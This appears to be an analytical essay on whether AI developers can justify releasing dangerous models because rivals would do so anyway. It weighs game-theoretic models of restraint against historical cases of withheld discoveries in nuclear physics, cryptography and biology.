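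The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* rejects this because it concedes too much. It argues that most people are already too reluctant to act alone, and that a general rule of conformity would slow progress everywhere. It recommends relying on arguments about specific harms instead. This objection is fair against a general rule, but weaker against one limited to irreversible releases. One reader comments that the model also assumes everyone shares an idea of the common good, which was hardly true of Ellsberg and the officials he exposed.

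Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, accepts the theory but thinks institutions often already deal with the problem. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the dangers. He argues that the curse matters most with rare disasters, weak regulation and new technologies, where no later check would catch a mistake. He gives future AI as an example of all three. An open-weight release fits this description well. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also warns that the least cautious developer may determine the outcome.

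### Choosing as if for everyone

The philosopher Immanuel Kant held that we should act only on principles we could want everybody to follow. A developer could apply this test by asking what would happen if every developer released a dangerous model whenever it expected its rivals to. Glover replied that such tests have to include the relevant facts, such as the fact that a rival chemist will take the job anyway.

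That reply works less well for the five developers. The rival chemist wants the job whatever George thinks, so his plans are a fixed part of George's situation. The developers' plans depend on what they expect of one another, so a principle that all five follow would change the facts that Glover wants to include. If they all followed "release if the others will", they could all release or all hold back. A better principle to test would be "hold back as long as the others do, and say so publicly". If everyone followed it, nobody would release. It also avoids the problem in Glover's example of the country that disarms alone, because a country following it would disarm only if others did.

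Some people go further and say that parties that reason alike should treat their choices as linked. The five developers hire from the same universities, face similar pressures and have read the same arguments. If one of them concludes that it should release, the others have probably concluded the same, so each should choose as though it were choosing for all five.

This could justify restraint even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a developer thinks the other four will all make the same choice it does with probability m, and will otherwise all make the opposite choice. With the payoffs in the first table, holding back is worth 10m and releasing is worth m + 12(1 − m). Holding back is better if m is above 57 per cent.

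The standard reply is that a developer's decision may be evidence of what its rivals will do, but has no causal effect on it. The developer does better by releasing in either case, getting 1 instead of 0 if its rivals have already decided to release, and 12 instead of 10 if they have decided to hold back. In the same way, two people with similar upbringings may make the same choice without either influencing the other. Philosophers still disagree about whether this kind of evidence should count in a decision. Even if it should, m may be low, because real developers differ in their finances, their governments and their beliefs about risk.

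A developer can often avoid this dispute, because its choices influence rivals that can see them. If it publicly holds back in March, a rival deciding in April can respond. Carlsmith makes his case for the stag hunt without what he calls "fancy decision theories".

### Rivals who will not reciprocate

The best answer to the collective objection is that some developers would release AI no matter what the others did. Carlsmith acknowledges that a party that doesn't believe in the risks may rush ahead regardless, and may not want an agreement under which everyone slows down. Restraint by the rest would then mainly change who leads. Axios reports that American companies and policymakers fear losing the lead to China if they slow down alone, and TechRadar reports in *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* that China has called the American proposals for a slowdown a "Cold War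 tactic".

One such developer can prevent cooperation in a stag hunt. With the payoffs in the second table, each of the five developers needed at least an 11 per cent chance that all the others would hold back. If one is only 5 per cent likely to hold back, the other four cannot reach that threshold, however much they trust one another.

It matters, though, whether this developer is indifferent to the danger or merely overconfident. Suppose four of the five agree not to release unless a majority thinks it safe, and the fifth insists on judging for itself. If the fifth has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging the model safe, the agreement still cuts the chance of a harmful release from 41 per cent to a little over 10 per cent. But if the fifth would release the model even knowing it was dangerous, the agreement prevents nothing once the fifth has a comparable model.

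Until then, the other four can hold back without falling behind, as long as nobody gives the fifth the weights or methods it needs to catch up sooner. Carlsmith calls holding back in this way "burning a lead". So the existence of a reckless rival doesn't by itself justify releasing now. The case for a release gets stronger as the rival gets closer, but it still depends on the safer-hands argument.

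### Evidence about which game developers are in

Public support for a slowdown is weak evidence of which game developers are in, because they would prefer general restraint to a general race in either one. More than a thousand employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a call for the tools to slow development together. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest American companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. This is evidence that the companies don't simply prefer to race, though companies that did could easily say the same thing.

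How a developer acts when it believes its rivals are holding back would be more informative. If the situation is a stag hunt, it would hold back too, even without a penalty for cheating, and would welcome inspections that proved it was. If the situation is a prisoner's dilemma, it would look for ways to continue in secret. Outsiders could also look at how a developer acts when it has a comfortable lead. If it keeps releasing at full speed, fear of its rivals was probably not what drove it.

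Experiments can show how people behave in such games, though not how companies do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players based their choices partly on their opponent's earlier moves, as people in a stag hunt would. But players who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, so a leading developer's promise of restraint is weak evidence of what it would do if it fell behind.

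## Would others have done it? Evidence from nuclear physics and cryptography

The claim that someone else would soon have done the same thing is hard to test, because once one party has acted, nobody can see what would otherwise have happened. Secret discoveries come closest to an experiment. If one group hides a result and another finds it independently, the time between the two discoveries is a replacement lag that publication has not distorted. Nuclear physicists and British government cryptographers both hid important results, and in December 2026 two AI developers announced that they were doing so too.

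### Why lists of simultaneous discoveries mislead

In 1876, Elisha Gray reached the patent office with his telephone a few hours after Alexander Graham Bell. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 inventions and discoveries that several people had made independently at about the same time. They concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once the conditions for it are in place, and does not depend on any one inventor. *Progression of the Inevitable* quotes their example of the steamboat, which had five rival claimants.

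The sociologist Robert Merton went further. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his 1961 suggestion that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples", including those that seem to have had only one discoverer. One of his examples was Henry Cavendish, many of whose discoveries remained unknown after his death until other scientists made them again.

These lists show that independent discovery happens, but not how often, because they leave out discoveries that only one person made. In *How common is independent discovery?*, Clancy looked instead for studies that count all the work in a field. In a 1966 survey of scientists, 1.2 per cent said somebody had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were halfway through their projects on average, about 2.5 per cent of projects would eventually be scooped. A study of protein structures found that 2.9 per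 cent had been worked out independently by two or more teams.

Suppose a scientist drops a project, and each year there is a 2 to 3 per cent chance that somebody else publishes the result. The chance that nobody has published it after 20 years is 54 to 67 per cent. Important problems attract more people, so Clancy also tries a rate of 10 per cent a year, which reduces that chance to 12 per cent. At that rate, somebody will very likely make the discovery within 20 years, but the average wait is still ten years. Evidence that somebody would have done it eventually can therefore be very weak evidence that somebody would have done it soon.

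In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Brian Potter studied about 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970. He found some kind of multiple effort for 105 of them, though this could be as little as an earlier description of a workable idea. Only 72, or 38 per cent, had more than one success or near-success. That share is much higher than Clancy's rates, probably because Potter chose famous inventions. It is still well below what Lemley claims in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, that two or more teams invent almost all significant new technologies at nearly the same time.

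Potter also had to exclude copies. Charles Goodyear and Thomas Hancock both developed ways to vulcanise rubber, but Hancock apparently started only after obtaining a sample of Goodyear's rubber and working out how it was made. A second inventor who copied the first doesn't show that the first was replaceable, and neither does a rival AI model whose developer learned from an earlier one.

There is also a bias in the other direction, because people stop looking for a discovery once somebody publishes it, so we don't see the rediscoveries that would otherwise have happened. Clancy therefore considers the Cold War, when Soviet and American mathematicians worked in partial isolation. Persi Diaconis, a Harvard mathematician, had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might be able to help. When contact resumed, he found that Soviet scientists had done a lot of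 work on such problems.

Merton (1963) qualified his claim in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, writing that discoveries are inevitable only under conditions that nobody had properly identified. We usually know who solved a problem but not how many others tried and failed. If fewer people work on a problem, he warned, the discovery "may become anything but inevitable", at least for a time. He was objecting to funders who wanted to avoid paying for duplicate research, but by the same reasoning, each group that stops working on a dangerous capability makes it less likely that anyone will achieve it soon.

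### The attempt to keep fission secret in 1939

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, began to worry about nuclear weapons years before anyone knew how to make one. In late 1938 and early 1939, scientists discovered that a neutron could split a uranium atom (fission). If each split released enough new neutrons to split more atoms, it would start a chain reaction, which could drive a power plant or a bomb. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* uses letters and interviews to reconstruct Szilard's campaign to keep this research from Germany.

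On 2 February 1939, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led a team in Paris, to say that physicists might need to stop publishing on the subject. He promised to send a cable if they agreed on anything. Two days later, Joliot-Curie got a letter from Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, where Szilard was also working. Fermi wrote that he was studying fission, as he supposed every nuclear physics laboratory was, and did not mention secrecy. No cable came, and in March the French team published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

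Fermi and the French both wrongly believed that scientists everywhere were working on the question. Only one group besides the French, at Columbia, was doing a similar experiment. It reached the same result by mid-March, so without the French the result would probably have come a few weeks later at most. But the Columbia physicists asked their journal to delay publishing their papers. Fermi disliked secrecy but said he would accept the majority's view.

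At the end of March, Szilard and his friends cabled Paris with a plan. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who made each discovery first, but the journals would not print them until it was safe. Meanwhile, cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two leading British physicists supported the plan. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, doubted it would work but went along with it, and a rival group in Washington promised to hold back its future papers.

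Joliot-Curie refused. He believed in open science, and his team could hardly imagine everyone keeping to such an unusual pact. If others published first, the French might lose the credit and the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They also thought manuscripts would leak to Germany and the Soviet Union, whose scientists already understood the importance of chain reactions. They cabled that the plan came too late because the American press had reported the Washington group's work. Szilard replied that this work concerned a harmless side effect, but Joliot-Curie still decided to publish. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official history, also attributes his refusal to an American publication.

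He based his decision partly on a mistaken expectation that the Americans would publish. They had agreed to wait, and they released their papers only after he refused. Restraint depended on trust, as in a stag hunt, and Szilard had given the French little reason to trust the plan. They had heard from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group, and Weart thinks a letter from Fermi or Bohr might have made the plan more believable.

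The French team's next paper, published on 22 April, estimated that each fission released between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government. In Germany, one physicist wrote to the education ministry and two other scientists to the War Office. Weart concludes that the French results prompted official research in both countries, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

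So a finding with a very short replacement lag still accelerated the race. Nobody can say by how much, because German scientists had helped to discover fission and might soon have measured the neutrons themselves. The Americans gained nothing by holding back, since they did so for only a few weeks, and they lost the chance to publish sooner.

### What physicists withheld in 1940

Scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission when war broke out in September 1939, but those in the United States did not. Szilard began by withholding his own work. In February 1940 he finished a paper showing that a nuclear reactor would probably work, and asked the journal not to print it.

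The next secret was more valuable. The reactor the physicists were planning needed a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon would work. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the measurement, and Fermi lost his temper. George Pegram, a senior colleague, persuaded him to keep it secret. German scientists later made their own measurement and wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. They relied instead on heavy water, which contains a rare form of hydrogen, and never got enough of it.

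In May 1940, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor could turn common uranium into a new element suitable for fission. This element was plutonium, later used in the bomb dropped on Nagasaki. Turner agreed to delay his paper, but in June two physicists at Berkeley published the first step of the same process because they hadn't seen its connection with fission.

Their paper brought protests from as far away as Britain and helped settle the argument. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee before publication. The committee let harmless papers through and showed the sensitive ones only to selected researchers. Breit expected to publish them all eventually with their original dates, so that the authors would get credit. Within weeks, and without government help, physicists had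 stopped sensitive fission research from appearing in American journals.

The German error about carbon lasted for the rest of the war, so this restraint may have kept the Germans from correcting it for nearly five years. Weart thinks publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war. That is possible, but carbon was only one of the obstacles. According to Wellerstein's *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (2015), the Germans decided in 1942 that building a bomb would take more effort than they could spare. With a correct measurement, they might have built a working reactor but still not a bomb.

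Secrecy also misled allies. French scientists who escaped to Britain in 1940 were committed to heavy water, and the British, like them, considered carbon an unlikely choice. Soviet scientists overlooked carbon at first too. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He inferred from their silence that they were working on a weapon, and wrote to Stalin to urge him to build one.

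### Was the bomb inevitable by 1945?

Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme to build an atomic bomb, because they feared that Hitler would get one first. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, warned that the Germans might be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before America's were due. Wellerstein points out that Compton had no intelligence about the German programme and assumed that the Germans knew as much as the Americans and had perhaps started earlier. The warning also supported Compton's request to speed up his own project.

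At about the same time, the Germans were deciding not to give the bomb priority, partly because they thought nobody else was likely to succeed either. Bernstein and Cassidy describe how captured German physicists believed they were far ahead of the Allies until they heard about Hiroshima. The Americans had overestimated the Germans, and the Germans had underestimated the Americans, because each assumed the other's position was much like its own.

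Compton's fear was reasonable in 1942, but the evidence for it weakened:

- In August 1943, according to Makhijani, an American committee still thought Germany might produce a usable bomb first if the war went on too long.
- By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was going nowhere.
- In January 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied that he could not rely on this until someone had explained away the remaining signs of German interest.
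- In February 1944 Henry Stimson, the US secretary of war, told members of Congress that America was probably in a race. In June he described the race in the past tense.
- In November 1944 Samuel Goudsmit, who led the scientists searching captured German sites, concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one in a reasonable time.

Groves's standard of proof made the inevitability argument almost impossible to refute. Intelligence officers could report that they had found no German bomb project, but they could not prove that none existed. Caution made sense when a mistake could have been disastrous. But as Wellerstein notes, the uncertainty was also convenient for Groves, because the possibility of a German bomb could justify nearly anything. A developer that demands proof that its rivals have nothing can justify nearly any release in the same way.

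Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, took the argument seriously enough to leave when it no longer applied. *Joseph Rotblat* reports that the physicist joined because he thought only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using a German one. In March 1944 he heard Groves say that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, then America's allies. When it became clear late that year that Germany had abandoned its project, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Wellerstein says that Rotblat was the only scientist to leave, but that he may also have had other motives.

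In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat gives the reasons for staying on the project that he heard from colleagues who had also joined because of Germany. Most often, they wanted to find out whether the bomb would work. Some thought it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He adds that most scientists had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how it would be used.

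Rotblat was one physicist among thousands of staff, and his departure does not seem to have delayed the bomb. Like Williams's chemist George, he could have stayed and truthfully said that the work would continue without him. The United States could not say the same of the project as a whole, because no other country was close to having a bomb in 1945. An employee of an AI company may likewise be right that someone else would do their job, but that would not show that another company would release the model.

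### Four years to a Soviet bomb

The United States tested its first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949, a replacement lag of four years and six weeks. The Soviet bomb closely followed the American plutonium design, which Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had passed to Soviet intelligence.

Historians disagree about how much time the spies saved. David Holloway, who wrote a standard history of the Soviet project, thought the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without them, which implies a saving of two or three years. Others estimate a year or two, because spies could not supply the uranium that the project badly needed. On Holloway's estimate, the Soviet Union would have been about six or seven years behind the United States without espionage, so spying shortened the lag by at least a third.

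Even four years may underestimate how much later the Soviets would have built a bomb if America had not. Hiroshima proved that the weapon worked, and two weeks later Stalin set up a special committee to build one as fast as possible. By then the American government had published Smyth's history, which described in general terms the methods that had succeeded. The four years show how quickly a determined rival could follow, but without the American bomb the Soviets would have had less reason to hurry and less idea of what would work.

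If the Allies had stopped work on the bomb in late 1944, the world would probably have gone at least four more years without nuclear weapons. The harm from stopping would have depended on how the war with Japan ended without it, which historians still debate. Keeping the bomb's design secret gained much less time, because Fuchs had already given it to the Soviets.

Some of the project's scientists thought other countries would get the bomb eventually, but did not treat this as a reason to carry on regardless. CERN Courier reports that members of the Chicago laboratory, including Szilard and James Franck, warned officials that the ideas behind the bomb could not stay secret. They saw this as a reason to prepare for a world in which many countries could build bombs, and looked to international control to do it.

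### Public-key cryptography

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. Public-key cryptography removed this need. In its simplest form, each person publishes one key, which anyone can use to lock a message, and keeps private a second key that unlocks it. The same ideas now protect much of the internet.

Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, discovered the main ideas of public-key cryptography first and kept them secret. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford, and then Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT, rediscovered them without knowing about the British work.

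| Idea | Secret discovery at GCHQ | Public discovery | Replacement lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coded messages are possible without a shared secret key | James Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 6 years 10 months |
| A working system that relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers | Clifford Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 | 3 years 5 months |
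| A way for two strangers to agree on a secret key in public | Malcolm Williamson, January 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 2 years 10 months |

GCHQ found the factoring system before the method for agreeing on a key, while the American researchers found them in the opposite order. Ralph Merkle, a student at Berkeley, had also begun work on a related idea in 1974. This is strong evidence that the discovery was highly replaceable. But we know about GCHQ's work only because outsiders repeated it and GCHQ then revealed it, in December 1997. If GCHQ made other discoveries that nobody has repeated, they may still be secret, so even this case has the same bias as Ogburn and Thomas's list.

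GCHQ's secrecy kept the technique from other governments and from criminals for three to seven years. The agency seems to have made little use of it in that time. The secrecy also delayed better protection for businesses and the public, and it let others get the patents and, for two decades, all the credit.

American officials worried that publication would help foreign governments protect their messages from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. In July 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned an engineering society that papers on cryptography might break weapons export laws. After taking legal advice, Hellman still spoke at a conference that autumn, presenting his students' work himself to protect them. In 1978 the government imposed secrecy orders on two patent applications for encryption devices, then lifted them after protests.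 A panel of academics and officials later recommended a voluntary system in which researchers could show papers to the NSA before publishing them.

Breit's committee had also been voluntary, but it had far more effect. In 1940 the main researchers feared the same enemy, and the most important results were still unpublished. By the time officials tried to restrain cryptographers, Diffie and Hellman's paper was already in print, and many researchers saw their work as a way to protect people's privacy. Restraint could achieve little by then, and it would have withheld a technique whose main use was defensive. The technique's benefits were therefore a better reason to publish than the likelihood that someone else would.

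### A warning without the methods

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement about cryptography. While testing unreleased models in recent months, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and kept their methods secret. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, newer systems meant to withstand future quantum computers.

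This is some of the most direct evidence of simultaneous discovery in AI, since neither company had published anything for the other to copy. But it is less precise than the GCHQ case. The companies withheld the exact dates, so outsiders know only that both discoveries happened within a few months of each other. It is also unclear from the statement whether they found the same weaknesses. And the two companies have similar models and test them for similar abilities, so their success is little help in predicting when a developer with weaker models would catch up.

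The statement includes a version of the inevitability argument. It points out that American laboratories are not the only ones, and cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The companies use this to defend looking for weaknesses and to urge everyone to replace vulnerable systems quickly, but not to defend publishing the attacks. If an adversary may soon find the same weakness, defenders need to know about it, but most don't need to know how to exploit it.

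In July, Anthropic had made a different choice and published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which described new attacks on a proposed digital signature system and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. The attacks did not affect any system in use, so publishing them put nobody at immediate risk. Rivals might have found either set of weaknesses, but only the later findings concerned systems people relied on.

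The warning allows time for repairs. Ma (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* that both companies brought forward the replacement of their own cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027. In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, Johnson (2026) takes the statement as a strong sign that no cryptographic catastrophe is imminent. But by Commey's test, the warning gives no head start to an organisation that is still replacing its systems when an attacker finds the weaknesses. If the weaknesses affect encryption, replacing it also won't protect messages that somebody has already intercepted and stored.

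Withholding the details also has drawbacks. Independent cryptographers can't check the findings or look for related weaknesses, and organisations can't tell from the statement which of their systems to replace first. Rivals also learn directly from the warning that a strong enough model can find these weaknesses, whereas Flyorov had to draw his inference from the absence of papers in journals. That knowledge may shorten the time defenders have.

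## Would others have done it? Evidence from biology

Biologists have often been better able than the physicists of 1939 to know who else could do the same work, because many of their fields are small and a few public agencies fund much of the research. Several times since 1974 they have argued openly about whether to stop a line of research, in one case before anyone could do the dangerous work.

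### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by combining DNA from different species. Some feared that altered bacteria might escape from a laboratory and spread cancer or antibiotic resistance. In April 1974 Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist who did such work himself, gathered seven scientists at MIT. Their open letter, printed in *Science* on 26 July, asked researchers everywhere to stop until an international conference had assessed the dangers. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, many scientists protested, but everyone observed the pause.

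Time's *Doomsday* explains that the letter's ban was a stopgap and covered only the types of experiment that seemed most dangerous. The magazine compares the appeal to the physicists' secrecy campaign of 1939, but the physicists kept experimenting and tried only to stop publication, whereas Berg's group asked people not to do the experiments.

The pause lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They decided that most of the work could restart, with stricter precautions for experiments they judged riskier, and that a few experiments should still wait. The following year the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the country's biology, made detailed safety rules a condition of its grants.

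The scientists feared an accident in their own laboratories, and they could lift the pause because sealed rooms, and bacteria too weak to live outside them, made such an accident less likely. Biologists could then get nearly all the benefit of the research at much less risk. A developer that publishes a model's weights has no equivalent precaution, because the danger comes from what strangers do with the model elsewhere.

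As far as anyone knows, no laboratory carried on with the experiments when others stopped in July 1974, although a biologist could plausibly have argued then that someone would. The methods were spreading quickly, the experiments were fairly cheap, and a laboratory that stopped might lose a discovery to one that carried on. Secret experiments would have been hard to detect, but they would have been nearly worthless to scientists who wanted credit, since they could not claim a discovery without admitting how they had made it.

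The scientists also lost little by waiting. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes how the experiment that worried scientists also encouraged entrepreneurs. Stanford applied for a patent on a basic method in November 1974, during the pause, but the pioneering company Genentech was not founded until 1976. A few years later, companies with investors to satisfy would probably have been harder to persuade to pause. Speaking out was hard on Berg, though. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) describes the threats of regulation and the political grandstanding that followed, and says he did not want to answer when asked if he regretted speaking out.

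### Two influenza papers and a board that changed its mind

H5N1 is a type of bird flu that rarely infects people, but by 2011 it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. That year Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin each reported making a version in the lab that could spread between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for humans. NIH had funded both teams.

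In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government on research that others could misuse, asked for the details of the H5N1 studies to be withheld. CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* reports that the board was worried about bioterrorism and accidental release. The board could not compel anyone, but NIH agreed with it, and *Science* and *Nature* held the papers back. *US Biosecurity Board Revises Stance on Mutant-Flu Studies* (Butler and Ledford, 2012) reports that the board also feared that publishing the details would draw more laboratories into the work and so make an accident more likely. If that was right, publication would itself have brought in some of the laboratories that, according to the inevitability argument, would have done the work anyway.

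In January 2012 about forty influenza researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in this kind of experiment. The same month, Kawaoka argued that enough information was already public for somebody to make such a virus, so withholding his paper would hinder legitimate scientists without stopping anyone malicious. His argument had some merit, because Fouchier had already described his own results at a conference in Malta the previous September, before the board made its request.

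The board changed its mind on 30 March, after seeing revised versions of both papers. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and a 12-to-6 vote to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further revision. Both papers came out within three months.

The official reasons had little to do with who else could repeat the experiments. NIH explained that the findings would help the people who watch for dangerous changes in wild flu viruses and did not seem to enable direct misuse. Officials also had no workable system for sending the withheld details only to the scientists who needed them. An AI developer, by contrast, can use a restricted release.

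Kawaoka's and Fouchier's teams reached similar results at about the same time, so Kawaoka's team could count Fouchier's as a replacement when asking whether its own restraint would matter. NIH could not, because it paid for both teams and could have turned both down. It would have to look for a third team with the skill, a secure laboratory and funding from elsewhere. AI developers are in the same position as the two teams. The existence of a rival shows that one company's restraint may achieve little, but doesn't show that restraint imposed by a government with authority over both companies would achieve little.

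The researchers' pause ran for just over a year instead of the planned 60 days. It held because few laboratories could do the work, they all knew one another, and most depended on public money. In October 2014 the US government began a three-year halt in funding for some experiments of this kind.

### Horsepox and the claim that everybody knew

The next dispute began only after the work was complete. By the summer of 2016, David Evans and Ryan Noyce, at the University of Alberta, had made horsepox virus from DNA ordered from a company for about $100,000. The virus doesn't infect people, but it is related to smallpox, which vaccination had eradicated by 1980. The news reached the press in 2017, and the journal *PLOS One* published the study in January 2018.

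Evans told CIDRAP, in *Step-by-step horsepox study stokes dual-use controversy*, "We haven't described anything that isn't well-known in the field." If that is right, the paper gave nobody a new ability. Critics disagreed. Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, argued that publication lowered the technical hurdles to making smallpox. Pandora Report's *The Synthesis of Horsepox Virus and the Failure of Dual-Use Research Oversight* (2018) said that the research had crossed a red line. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (2018), also critical, accepts that making the virus was physically harmless. Its concern is information hazards, which are dangers that come from spreading true information.

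Evans's defence fits awkwardly with what he and his colleague wrote later that year. Noyce and Evans (2018), in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, called horsepox the largest virus yet assembled and said it showed that probably no virus was beyond the reach of the technology. The work would have shown little if everyone in the field had already been sure of that.

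Both sides may be right about different readers. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue that a publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it themselves. An expert on these viruses may have learned little from the paper. Someone less skilled could learn that the project was possible and follow an approach that had worked, without repeating the failed attempts. Soviet physicists had both kinds of help, since Hiroshima showed them that an atomic bomb was possible and Klaus Fuchs told them about a design that had worked.

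Even if many laboratories could have made horsepox, one of them would also have needed a reason to. Seth Lederman's drug company backed the work because it wanted the virus for a vaccine and thought no natural sample was available. In fact, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had an available sample, and Michigan Public (2018) reports that Evans had traced it there in 2014. When asked whether he would have wanted the synthesis if he had known he could get a natural sample, Lederman answered "No." So the project went ahead partly because of a misunderstanding, and nothing suggests that a second team was about to start. People who say that others would have done it usually offer evidence that others were able to, which is easier to show than that they would have chosen to.

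Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asks whether the horsepox work was a case of the unilateralist's curse, in which one scientist out of a hundred goes ahead with work that should be left alone. It fits well, because nobody had asked the field to hold back in the way Berg asked his in 1974. A private company was also paying for the work, so the public agencies that had restrained the influenza researchers had much less influence.

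### A warning before anyone could do it

Mirror life is a hypothetical kind of organism built entirely from mirror images of the molecules in living things. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had hoped to create it, called for nobody to do so. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that mirror bacteria might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and spread with few natural enemies. They thought the ability to make these bacteria was at least ten years away and would take large investments.

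Adamala and colleagues recommended that funders refuse to support any attempt to create a mirror bacterium, and that governments consider controls on some of the steps leading up to one. They did not recommend restricting research on individual mirror molecules, which may make good medicines and cannot reproduce. They also argued that a living mirror bacterium would bring little benefit because there are other ways to make the molecules, so scientists were giving up very little by not creating one.

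Public agencies in the United States, China and Europe had supported work toward mirror life, and as late as 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a project to build mirror cells. Ireland (2026) reports in *Danger in the mirror* that these projects have since shrunk or ended and that several American funders have ruled out paying for mirror life. Two of the 38 scientists wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as their team knew, all research aimed at making mirror bacteria had stopped. At a February 2025 meeting marking 50 years since Asilomar, nearly 100 people signed a statement against creating mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks.

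The agreement also includes people in both the United States and China, whose rivalry AI companies most often cite as a reason not to slow down. *GCBR Organization Updates, July 2026* (2026), a newsletter from biosecurity groups, reports a joint statement by an American organisation and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association that mirror organisms should never be created. The Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group* is drafting policies to prevent their creation, and one of its four chairs heads an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

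None of this is binding. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium, but by February 2026 no major scientific body had adopted one. Support is weaker outside the groups that organised the warning. The University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with 'Mirror Life'* describes a poll of 125 people at an American meeting, many of them in biosafety or research oversight. Asked whether to prohibit research aimed at creating mirror organisms at this stage, 27 per cent said yes, 31 per cent said no and 42 per cent were unsure.

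People also disagree about the steps leading to a mirror cell. One component would make useful drugs easier to manufacture but would also bring a living mirror cell much closer. Some people want it for the drugs, but a biosecurity expert quoted by Ireland would rather nobody made it. A ban on the final step alone could leave scientists free to get so close that the final step became cheap. In March 2026, the UN's scientific advisers warned that continued progress could lower the cost and so increase "the range of actors" able to try (quoted in another article by Ireland, *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea*, 2026).

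Two years of restraint is therefore modest evidence, because nobody could have succeeded in that time. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, November 2026) still estimated that creating mirror life would become possible in ten to thirty years. But the decision to stop removed the people most likely to create it first, so any estimate of when "somebody else" will do it should now be later than it was in 2023.

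### What made restraint hold or fail

| Case | Groups able to do it | Cost | Could others see it? | Who paid | What stopping gave up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | A growing number | Fairly low | Yes, once published | Mostly public agencies | A few months |
| H5N1, 2012 | A few specialist laboratories | High, because of the secure facilities | Yes, in a small field | NIH, for both teams | Help in watching wild viruses |
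| Horsepox, 2016 | Probably many | About $100,000 for the DNA | Hardly, until it was finished | A drug company | A possible vaccine |
| Mirror life, since 2024 | None yet | Very high | Mostly, through public grants | Mostly public agencies | Little |

Four cases can't prove which feature matters most, especially since several of the features tend to occur together. But they are evidence against the idea that restraint is hopeless once many groups are able to do something. A growing number of laboratories could have done the experiments paused in 1974, but the pause held. The horsepox team differed from Berg's colleagues mainly in that they had a private backer and hadn't been asked by their peers to wait.

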